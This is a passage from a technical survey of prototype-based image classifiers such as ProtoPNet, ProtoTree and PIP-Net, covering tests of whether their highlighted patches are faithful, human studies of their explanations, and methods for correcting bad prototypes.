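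Cropping affects accuracy even more. Lin and Wright report 76.1% for ProtoPNet with DenseNet-161, while Ma and colleagues report 80.1% with the same backbone. Chen and colleagues reported 75.7% for this model on full photographs and 80.1% on cropped ones, so Lin and Wright probably used full photographs. If so, DAPL's 81.7% is better than TesNet's 81.5% by more than the 0.2-point difference in the table suggests.

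The four designs that Ma and colleagues compared, all using DenseNet-161, were 80.1% to 81.5% accurate on birds and 88.7% to 92.6% accurate on cars. Someone who mainly wants accuracy on birds should probably look for a better backbone first, and choose the arrangement of prototypes for the kind of explanation it gives.

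## Checking that the highlighted patch is what the network used

A ProtoPNet can compute a similarity score correctly and still highlight the wrong pixels as the reason for it. It produces the highlight in a separate step, by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores. The class score doesn't depend on this step, so errors in the highlighting don't affect the network's accuracy.

ProtoPNet enlarges its grid of 49 scores by cubic interpolation, so the smooth contours of its heat maps come from the interpolation rather than the network. ProtoTree keeps only the highest score and sets the other 48 to zero before enlarging, so its highlighted spot looks much the same in every photograph. Both methods assume that a vector describes the pixels directly beneath it, although its receptive field may cover the whole photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch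 visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

A checker should start with the location of the highlighted patch, since several later tests rely on it. The next step is to find out which property of the patch produced the match, and whether the match still holds after changes a person would hardly notice. The checker should then test the model as a whole, to see whether each prototype consistently matches one body part and how many prototypes are needed to explain an answer.

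### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If the highlighted pixels produced the score, blacking them out should lower it. Xu-Darme and colleagues tried this on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. For a photograph $x$, let $s(x)$ be the prototype's highest similarity score and $x_a$ the same photograph with the most important $a$% of its pixels blacked out. They computed the ratio

$$\tau(a) = \frac{s(x_a)}{s(x)}$$

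at the original position in the grid, and averaged it over deletions from 0% to 2%. A ratio near 1 means that the deleted pixels hardly mattered. On a 224-pixel photograph, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one patch. They stopped there because a photograph with large black areas is out-of-distribution, and the network may respond to it erratically.

They compared the enlarged map with two saliency methods that trace the score back to the pixels. SmoothGrads measures how the score changes with each pixel, averages the result over ten noisy copies of the photograph and multiplies it by the pixel's value. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) starts from the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. A random map served as the baseline. These are the average ratios for test photographs, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, where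 lower is better:

| Model and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's enlarged maps were barely better than random ones. The methods differed least on cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of the frame, so any map is likely to land on it.

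The table can't be used to rank the two models. When the team extended the deletion to 10% of the pixels, ProtoPNet's prototypes lost four-fifths of their similarity before 2% were deleted, while ProtoTree's lost that much only after about 7%. ProtoTree's prototypes evidently depend on larger areas, so any map will look worse for them within the 2% limit. The ratios also varied a lot from patch to patch, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 for most entries in the table, so a good average doesn't guarantee a good result for any single picture.

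### Backgrounds that are not there

A misplaced highlight can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines in CUB-200-2011 to check this, counting a highlighted patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs appeared to be background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5% for the same model. In one example, the enlarged maps suggested that ProtoTree was comparing only tree branches, but it was also using the bird. The green leaf that seemed to separate catbirds from terns may have been a similar case.

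Other prototypes did respond to the background. In a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, replacing the enlarged map with PRP reduced the share of background prototypes only from 15.4% to 10.0%. The 5% threshold is also lenient, because a patch that is 90% sky still counts as bird.

The opposite error, in which the picture hides a real bias, is more dangerous. In the longer *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise pictures did this. This kind of bias arises when one class's photographs share an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark, and the network learns the mark instead of the object.

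Drawing the pictures with PRP or SmoothGrads fixes both errors. This requires more computation but no retraining. ProtoPShare, ProtoPool and TesNet reuse ProtoPNet's code for drawing pictures, so they probably need the same fix.

### Disturbing everything else

Deleting the highlighted pixels shows whether they matter, but other pixels may matter too. Sacha and colleagues therefore proposed measures of spatial misalignment, the mismatch between the highlighted region and the region that determines the score. The test is to alter only the pixels outside the highlighted region and see what changes.

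Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, adapted these measures. They drew a box $b$ around the most relevant 5% of pixels and added weak random noise outside it. They then ran the network again to get a new box $b'$ and a new score $s'$:

$$\text{location change} = 1 - \frac{|b\cap b'|}{|b\cup b'|} \qquad \text{score change} = \frac{|s-s'|}{s}$$

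If a box 50 pixels square moves 25 pixels to the right, the old and new boxes share 1,250 pixels and together cover 3,750, so the location change is 0.67. If the score falls from 2.4 to 1.8, the score change is 0.25. Both changes would be zero if the original box contained everything that mattered. They would also be zero for a box around the entire photograph, because there would be no pixels outside it to disturb, so this test should be used together with the deletion test.

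Schlinge and colleagues applied the test to PRP pictures of birds. The results were best for PIP-Net, worse for ProtoPNet and worst for ProtoPool. The researchers concluded that ProtoPNet's prototypes respond to broader regions than the ones PRP marks. PRP is clearly better than enlarging the grid, but it doesn't fully correct the misalignment, which comes partly from the features.

### Colour, shape or texture

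A correctly placed box around a bird's feet doesn't show whether the network matched their colour or their shape. LucidPPN separates colour from shape by design, but most networks mix them. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) measures how much each property contributes to the match in a trained network by altering one property of the photograph at a time.

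Their program makes five altered copies of each photograph. It shifts the hues in one copy, weakens the saturation in another and lowers the contrast in a third. It displaces the pixels along a sine wave in the fourth to change shapes, and smooths away fine detail with a denoising filter in the fifth to change texture. The team set the strength of each alteration so that all five moved the feature vectors by the same average distance, because otherwise a property might seem important only because the program had altered it more.

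For property $i$, prototype $j$ and photograph $k$, the importance is the fall in the similarity score, measured at the same patch before and after the alteration:

$$\phi^{i,j,k}_{\text{local}} = g_{j,k} - \hat g_{i,j,k}$$

To describe a prototype in general, the program averages these values over the training photographs, weighting each by its original similarity score:

$$\phi^{i,j}_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_k \phi^{i,j,k}_{\text{local}}\; g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}$$

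Suppose a beak prototype scores 4.0, 3.0 and 0.2 on three photographs, and shifting the hue lowers these scores by 1.5, 0.9 and 0. The plain average of the drops is 0.8, but the third photograph hardly contains the beak, so it provides no evidence about whether the beak's colour matters. Weighting each drop by the original score gives an average of (6.0 + 2.7 + 0) / 7.2 = 1.21.

Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes. Saturation and contrast had only moderate influence, while the importance of hue, shape and texture differed widely between prototypes. The image for one prototype showed red webbed feet. Its score depended mainly on hue, and the test photographs of other species that best matched it showed red feet, though a person might have taken it for a prototype of webbing. The image for another prototype appeared to show a red eye, but hue mattered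 little to its score, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye.

The same scores help find redundant prototypes. Among the 9,000 pairs of prototypes that shared a class, 63 were identical and another 93 were nearly identical. Most of the nearly identical pairs also depended on the same properties, so the second prototype lengthened the explanation without adding much. A few pairs looked alike but depended on different properties.

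Because the program alters the whole photograph, the method works even if the heat map is misplaced. But the patch has a wide receptive field, so changes to the background may also affect the score. The alterations also overlap somewhat, since smoothing the texture can blur an outline. Printing these scores beside an ambiguous exemplar addresses the ambiguity and takes five extra runs of the network per photograph.

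### Changes that a person would hardly notice

JPEG compression shrinks an image file by discarding detail, leaving faint artefacts. In a collection assembled from several sources, compressed images may be more common in some classes than in others. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects a ProtoPNet. They compressed all training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species to 20% quality and left those of the other 100 untouched.

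They then compared compressed and original versions of the same test photographs. In their examples, the scores of the best-matching prototypes fell sharply without the compression artefacts, and other prototypes often became the best matches. The scores fell by different amounts, so rescaling them wouldn't correct the problem. The table shows accuracy on test photographs with the same pattern of compression as the training photographs, and on test photographs with no compression. The last two columns are for networks trained with the remedy described below.

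| Backbone | Same compression | No compression | Remedy, same compression | Remedy, no compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. They were more accurate with this clue than ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs, which reached 76% to 80% with the same backbones, but they lost almost half their accuracy without it. That is roughly the loss one would expect if they failed on most of the birds from the compressed species. Yet the explanations showed ordinary patches of birds, and nothing in them indicated that the compression artefacts mattered. Nauta's five alterations probably wouldn't have identified the cause either, because they don't include compression.

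To remedy this, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, so that compression no longer carried information about the species. The gap between the two test sets shrank to less than two percentage points. The similarity scores became much steadier, though some unexplained changes remained. On uncompressed photographs, the ResNet-34 version was about two points less accurate than an ordinary ProtoPNet.

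This remedy works only for disturbances the builder has thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues mention lighting, zoom, motion and the recording device as other possible sources. A checker should therefore rerun the network on a sample of photographs with small changes of each kind and see whether the same prototypes still rank highest. People can also deliberately make these explanations misleading.

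### The same body part in every photograph

The tests so far examine individual matches. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) defines two scores for a whole model, using the 15 body parts labelled in the bird photographs.

For each prototype, their program goes through the test photographs of the prototype's class. It places a box 72 pixels square around the peak of the enlarged activation map and records which labelled parts are inside. Let $a_i$ be the share of photographs in which part $i$ is in the box. The prototype counts as consistent if the largest of these shares is at least 0.8. With $M$ prototypes, the consistency score is

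$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\max_i a_i^{(j)} \ge 0.8\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the stability score, the program adds random noise to each photograph and checks whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. It computes the share of photographs in which this holds and averages that share over all prototypes.

As an invented example, take one prototype and five test photographs:

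| Photograph | Parts in the box | Parts after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak, eye | beak, eye |
| 2 | beak, eye | beak |
| 3 | beak | beak |
| 4 | beak, eye, crown | beak, eye, crown |
| 5 | wing | wing |

The beak is in the box in four of the five photographs. That is a share of 0.8, just enough for the prototype to count as consistent. The parts in the box stay the same in four of the five photographs, so the prototype's stability is also 0.8. Photograph 5 counts as stable although the match is on the wrong part, and photograph 2 counts as unstable although the box barely moved. If the model had three more prototypes with largest shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, two of the four would be consistent, and the model's consistency score would be 50%.

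Huang and colleagues scored five existing designs and their own. One of them, Deformable ProtoPNet, has prototypes made of several pieces that can move relative to one another. These are the results with a ResNet-34 backbone:

| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
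| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

With other backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency was at most 31.6%, so more than two-thirds of its prototypes did not consistently match the same object part. Readers can easily miss this when a paper shows only a few well-chosen examples.

Huang and colleagues also report that more accurate designs tend to be more consistent, though the relation is too loose to infer consistency from accuracy. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, ProtoTree's accuracy rose to 82.2%, but its consistency was still only 16.4%.

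The scores also have weaknesses. The box covers a tenth of the photograph, and several labelled parts are close together on the head, so a head prototype can pass more easily than a wing prototype. The program uses the enlarged map to place the box, so a low score may be partly due to the highlighting.

Huang and colleagues trace the inconsistency to two causes and propose a remedy for each. One cause is that deep layers lose track of where things are. Early layers have small receptive fields and preserve positions better, so an additional loss makes the deep feature map imitate the spatial pattern of an early one. For each pair of positions $i$ and $j$, let $t_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of their two vectors. With $Z$ positions, the loss is

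$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{Z^2}\sum_{i,j}\max\big(|t_{ij}^{\text{deep}} - t_{ij}^{\text{early}}| - 0.1,\; 0\big)$$

If the vectors for the head and the branch are very different in the early layer, the loss discourages the deep layer from making them alike. It ignores differences of up to 0.1.

The other cause is competition between classes. A prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the field sparrow's, which looks almost the same. Refitting ProtoPNet's last layer can even give a prototype a negative weight for its own class. Huang and colleagues therefore compute each class's score from only its own prototypes, with positive weights that add up to 1. With ResNet-34, this change raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%, and the alignment loss raised it to 70.6%. Both changes also raised accuracy.

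### Three networks under the same conditions

For a comparison on equal terms, Schlinge and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid, and measured them in 22 ways. They also tested a ProtoPNet after the pruning that is meant to remove background prototypes. The results on cropped bird photographs include:

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Active per photograph | Negative weights per positive weight |
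|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 | 0.19 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0.00 |

A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in that photograph. Two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes are active for a typical bird, which shows that they discriminate poorly. An explanation involves fewer prototypes than this, because many of the active ones have no weight for the winning class.

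Pruning removed about 5% of the prototypes and hardly changed the share of highlighted area that fell on the background. Builders therefore can't rely on pruning to remove background prototypes.

PIP-Net did best on most measures. Its prototypes highlighted clearly separate places and were the most stable when the team changed a photograph's brightness, contrast and colours, added noise, and compressed and blurred it. PIP-Net is trained on altered copies of each photograph, which rewards this stability.

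Even so, all the models had low consistency. A prototype usually looked like a clear concept in one photograph but corresponded to several concepts across the test set. Misplaced highlights are probably not the main cause, because Schlinge and colleagues measured consistency with PRP instead of enlarged maps. They also averaged the shares of all parts instead of applying a threshold, so their figures are not comparable with Huang's.

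The ranking may not carry over to other images. On two collections of animal photographs, PIP-Net highlighted more background than it did on birds, while ProtoPool highlighted less. The shared training conditions also lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with the original papers, and PIP-Net normally uses a finer grid of 28 by 28. The comparison therefore shows how the designs behave under ordinary, imperfect training rather than at their best.

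### How many prototypes guarantee the answer

An explanation normally shows a fixed number of the best matches, and the reader can't tell whether they were enough to determine the prediction. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's similarities to the prototypes that guarantees the network's prediction. Any image for which the same facts hold must get the same label, whatever its other similarities are. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from ProtoPNet to networks that measure similarity in other ways.

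In the simplest version, the program lists prototypes in descending order of similarity score and stops as soon as the answer is certain. Suppose a network has two prototypes, a head and a wing, for each of two sparrow species. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. The clay-coloured sparrow's head scores 4 and its wing 3, while the Brewer's sparrow's wing scores 2 and its head 0.5.

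The program lists the clay-coloured head first. All unlisted scores must then lie between 0 and 4, so the clay-coloured sparrow has at least 4 points, but Brewer's sparrow could have as many as 8. After the program adds the clay-coloured wing, no unlisted score can exceed 3. The clay-coloured sparrow then has exactly 7 points and Brewer's sparrow has at most 6, so the two listed scores guarantee the answer.

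Real networks need much longer lists. With ten prototypes per class, each of the 199 rival species might have ten unlisted prototypes that all score as high as the last one listed. The program has to continue until that ceiling is too low for any rival to win. These are the average results on birds:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1.0 |
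| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 0.3 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 0.2 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.1 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 1.0 |

Nobody will read a list of 314 prototypes, but the ten that ProtoPNet would normally display are far too few to give a guarantee. For PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian version, the length of the list needed also varies widely between photographs, with standard deviations more than twice the averages.

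The lists are long partly because the method allows for the worst case, including combinations of scores that no real photograph would produce. Geometry can exclude some of them. If a patch $z$ is at distance $d(z,p_1)$ from one prototype, its distance from another must satisfy

$$|d(p_1,p_2)-d(z,p_1)| \;\le\; d(z,p_2) \;\le\; d(p_1,p_2)+d(z,p_1)$$

For example, if the patch is at distance 1 from the first prototype, and the two prototypes are 5 apart, the patch is at least 4 from the second. By ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the second prototype is at most 0.06. Combining several such distances confines the patch to a smaller region. The argument is simpler for PIP-Net, because the values for each patch add up to 1. If the listed prototypes have values totaling 0.95 for a patch, no other prototype can have a value above 0.05 there.

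These arguments use facts about individual patches, so each item in the lists pairs a patch with a prototype. For ProtoPNet on birds, the tightest version still needed 1,349 pairs and averaged about 40 minutes per photograph. For TesNet and the Gaussian version, the calculations on birds did not finish in the time allowed.

Soria and colleagues recommend a network with few weights, none of them negative, if short guarantees matter. PIP-Net's result on birds supports this, but on images of 102 kinds of flowers it needed 103 prototypes even with the method that gave the shortest list. The guarantee covers only the feature vectors, so the heat maps for a sufficient list of prototypes can still be misplaced.

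## Having people judge and correct the prototypes

Even if a short list of prototypes guarantees a network's answer, it is useless to a reader who can't see what the matching patches have in common. Automatic metrics of faithfulness and consistency can't show whether people see the similarity, so several research groups have asked people to judge the explanations. Repairing a model also requires human judgment, because someone first has to recognise that a prototype is bad.

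### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, participants rated their experience of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain with heat maps: GradCAM, which makes them post hoc, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the bird species so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

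In the agreement task, a participant saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, the participant saw explanations for four different species beside the same photograph and picked the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results for birds, with the last column limited to photographs that the network had classified correctly:

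| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. They believed the fewest with ProtoPNet, but the benefit to a user would be small. Suppose a ProtoPNet is right about 80% of photographs and a user keeps only the predictions whose explanations convince her. At the rates in the table, 85% of the predictions she keeps would be right, but so would 70% of those she rejects.

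The last column is not an entirely fair comparison of the methods, because the tasks differed. ProtoTree's full explanations had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants saw most of the path through the tree already completed and made only the last two comparisons themselves. Confusion about trees probably doesn't explain their poor results, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree.

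For GradCAM and BagNet, the team repeated the distinction task on photographs that the network had misclassified. GradCAM's result fell from 71.2% to 26.4%, which is close to guessing. The team didn't run this test on the two prototype networks, so HIVE can't show whether their explanations help a person find the right species when the network got it wrong.

Participants also rated how similar the matching patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings were practically unrelated to the network's similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, where a negative value apparently means agreement. Neither was statistically significant, but the reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten points, which could easily miss a moderate relationship. The evidence that the network's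 similarity scores don't match people's judgments is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

Participants still valued having explanations. On average, they said an unexplained model would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they preferred it for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one such as interpreting road scenes for a self-driving car. They answered after learning how badly they had done, but the question was hypothetical, and their preference doesn't show whether the explanations would make them safer.

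### Good patches, good matches and predictable answers

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to parts of HIVE's design. They argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people disagree about what each grade means. ProtoPNet's rectangles can also include parts of the bird that had nothing to do with the match. They therefore asked people to choose between examples and outlined only the region where the activation exceeded 70%.

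Their experiments covered six prototype networks, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. One of them, SPARROW, adds losses to ProtoPNet that are meant to make each prototype narrower and distinct from the others. Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a qualifying test, and each batch of questions included examples with known answers to catch careless workers.

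In the first experiment, workers saw two prototypes from different networks and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject and nothing else. They could also answer "both" or "none". In the second, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and its match in a new photograph, and chose the pair whose marked regions showed the same thing. In the third, they saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the network had predicted.

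| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Network's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but less than half of its matches, so the first two measures can differ widely. A paper that shows only attractive prototypes would therefore mislead readers, because "this looks like that" is a claim about the match between a prototype and the image.

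Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to training, in which the network only has to learn to place a patch closer to the right class's prototype than to those of the other classes. A patch and its prototype can meet this condition and still look quite different to a person. One TesNet with a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched.

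The high figures in the last column show that people can follow ProtoPNet's way of adding up evidence, but not that they understand why the patches match. Each prototype came with its class number and a relative confidence, so a worker could ignore the pictures and choose the class with the most entries near the top. The experiment also left out every photograph for which using only the ten prototypes would have changed the network's answer. For ProtoPool, ten prototypes gave the same answer as the full model for only 12% of bird photographs.

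Someone who can guess a network's answer cannot necessarily predict its errors. A worker may correctly say that the network will choose species 3 without knowing whether the bird belongs to species 3. Supervising a network requires predicting its errors. Of these experiments, HIVE's agreement task came closest to testing that ability, and it gave the least encouraging result.

### What makes a prototype readable

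Some of these failures are visible in the prototypes themselves. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, propose four criteria for a prototype that a person can use:

- It shows a distinct thing that people recognise, rather than a vague contour or a colour in the background.
- It differs in meaning from the other prototypes.
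- It still matches the same thing after a change of size, position or angle.
- It is relevant to the task, as a wheel is to recognising a car and a pedestrian is not.

ProtoPNet often violated the second criterion. For the western grebe, a water bird, five of the ten prototypes showed the neck, and the red-breasted merganser had two background prototypes from the same training photograph. ProtoPNet also had trouble with the third criterion. When the team cropped a photograph of a grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes came from other species, and after a 25-degree rotation, one of the closest was a background patch from another species. ProtoTree's path did not change in either case, but many of its prototypes had no visible connection with the species at the end of the path.

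A test with computer-rendered shapes suggests why duplicate prototypes are hard to avoid. Each class contained two shapes that appeared in no other class, and ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class, so a person would expect one prototype for each shape. Instead, the two prototypes usually represented similar features, because one shape was enough to identify the class and training did not reward learning the other.

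Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also asked 15 people to guess a class from its prototypes, choosing from ten everyday classes such as snowmobile and toaster. The participants were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. They unanimously judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be useful. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the classes were very different and some prototypes showed the entire object. In Davoodi's table, people accepted nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes, but the 55% here shows that a clear patch can still tell people little about the class.

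### Marking a bad prototype and retraining

If a person deletes a patch of sky from the prototypes for a bird, the network may learn another patch of sky the next time it trains. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, which stores the person's objection and applies it throughout retraining.

In each round, the program shows the user the training photographs that activate each prototype most, five per prototype in the bird experiments, and highlights the region that activates it. If that region is irrelevant to the class, the user marks it. The program then cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation and adds its feature vector to a set of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all. The user can also mark good regions as valid. The program then fine-tunes the network and shows the new prototypes,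 and the rounds continue until the user finds nothing wrong.

Fine-tuning uses ProtoPNet's ordinary losses and two new ones. Let $P_k$ be the prototypes of class $k$, $F_k$ its forbidden patches and $V_k$ its valid ones, and let $s(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{f})$ be the similarity score between a prototype and a patch. With $K$ classes, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max_{\mathbf{p}\in P_k,\,\mathbf{f}\in F_k} s(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{f}) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{remember}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\min_{\mathbf{p}\in P_k,\,\mathbf{v}\in V_k} s(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{v})$$

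The first loss finds the prototype of each class that most resembles a forbidden patch and pushes the two apart. The second finds the prototype and valid patch that resemble each other least and pulls them together, so that the network keeps good prototypes while it unlearns bad ones. Taken literally, the second formula rewards making every prototype of a class resemble every valid patch, so giving it a high weight might encourage the duplicates that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues complain about.

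### A tern recognised by the water

A hypothetical small ProtoPNet separates black terns from gray catbirds. It has two prototypes for each species, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. Nearly all the terns in the training photographs are flying over water.

Someone inspecting the prototypes notices that one tern prototype seems to show water. The enlarged heat map may have marked the wrong place, so she redraws the patch with PRP. The five best-matching training photographs still show water at the highlighted place. In a test photograph, the tern scores 5.30 points, 4.61 of them from this prototype, while the catbird scores 1.79.

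To test whether the classification depends on the water, she cuts out the tern and pastes it onto foliage. The water prototype now adds only 0.10 points, and the network classifies the bird as a catbird. When she pastes a catbird over water, it is classified as a tern. These two tests are much stronger evidence of the fault than the picture was.

She marks the water as forbidden for terns and starts the fine-tuning. The old prototype came from exactly such a patch, so its similarity to the forbidden patch starts near the maximum of 9.21, and the forgetting loss pushes it away. Suppose that it settles on the bill. After projection and a new fit of the last layer, with the weights again 1 and 0, she repeats the tests:

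| Photograph | Before: tern / catbird | After: tern / catbird |
|---|---|---|
| Tern over water | 5.30 / 1.79 | 3.09 / 1.79 |
| Same tern on foliage | 0.79 / 1.79 | 2.48 / 1.79 |
| Catbird over water | 4.70 / 3.09 | 0.79 / 3.09 |

All three answers are now right. The tern's score still drops by 0.61 points when it moves from water to foliage, because the bill's receptive field includes some of the surroundings. The network is also less confident about terns over water than before, as expected now that it no longer uses an easy clue.

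Besides these photographs, she should measure accuracy on a large set with swapped backgrounds and on ordinary test photographs, since cutting and pasting leaves artificial edges that the network might respond to. She also has to look through the prototypes of both species again. When Bontempelli and colleagues removed tree branches from one species' prototypes, the network learned to use a chain instead.

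### What the corrections achieved and what they cost

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species, three of which had a coloured square added to every training photograph but not to the test photographs. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did badly on the test. With one marked example for each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on clean photographs. An earlier method, which requires a person to mask the irrelevant pixels, did worse even with masks for all the training photographs. However, the squares were easy to target because each looked the same wherever it appeared.

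They then chose five species for which the network relied heavily on natural backgrounds such as sky and branches. F1 combines how many of a species' photographs the network identifies with how often it is right when it names that species, and a perfect score is 1. The average F1 across the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62, with gains for four and a small loss for the fifth. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88, so the explanations improved more than the classifications.

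The largest gain came in recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays, where F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Classifiers for this task tend to rely on traces of how a hospital made or labelled its images, but those traces didn't help in this test because the training and test images came from different collections. An F1 of 0.54 would still be far too low for use on patients.

The user's workload depends on the number of prototypes. If each prototype is shown on five photographs, five species with two prototypes each require 50 judgments per round, and two rounds of corrections were enough for the birds. A standard bird ProtoPNet, with 2,000 prototypes, would require 10,000 judgments per round. The builder of a model that size would have to limit inspection to suspicious classes, such as those that lose the most accuracy when backgrounds change. The user must also recognise what is irrelevant, which is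 easy for a coloured square and much harder for a shadow on an X-ray.

### Choosing another model that fits equally well

Donnelly and colleagues, who complained of slow retraining, avoid it by computing many acceptable models in advance. They start from one trained ProtoPNet, keep its backbone and prototypes fixed, and look at all the last-layer settings that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. These models form a Rashomon set, an idea that Rudin's case for interpretable models also relies on.

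Listing every model in the set would be impossible, but its approximate shape has a simple formula. Let $\mathbf{w}^*$ be the best weights, $\mathbf{H}$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at that point, and $\tau$ the extra loss that the user is willing to accept. The set is then roughly an ellipsoid:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)^\top\mathbf{H}\,(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*) \le \tau$$

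Removing prototype $j$ means setting its weight to zero and letting the other weights adjust. The smallest possible increase in the loss is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(\mathbf{H}^{-1})_{jj}}$$

If $\Delta_j$ is at most $\tau$, a model without the prototype exists in the set, and the program can find its weights at once.

Suppose two prototypes both have a weight of 1 and $\tau$ is 0.05. If they respond to different things, $\mathbf{H}$ might have 0.2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.10, which is above $\tau$. If they are near duplicates, the off-diagonal entries might be 0.16 instead. Removing one then raises the loss by only 0.036, which is below $\tau$, and the weight of the other rises from 1 to 1.8 to compensate.

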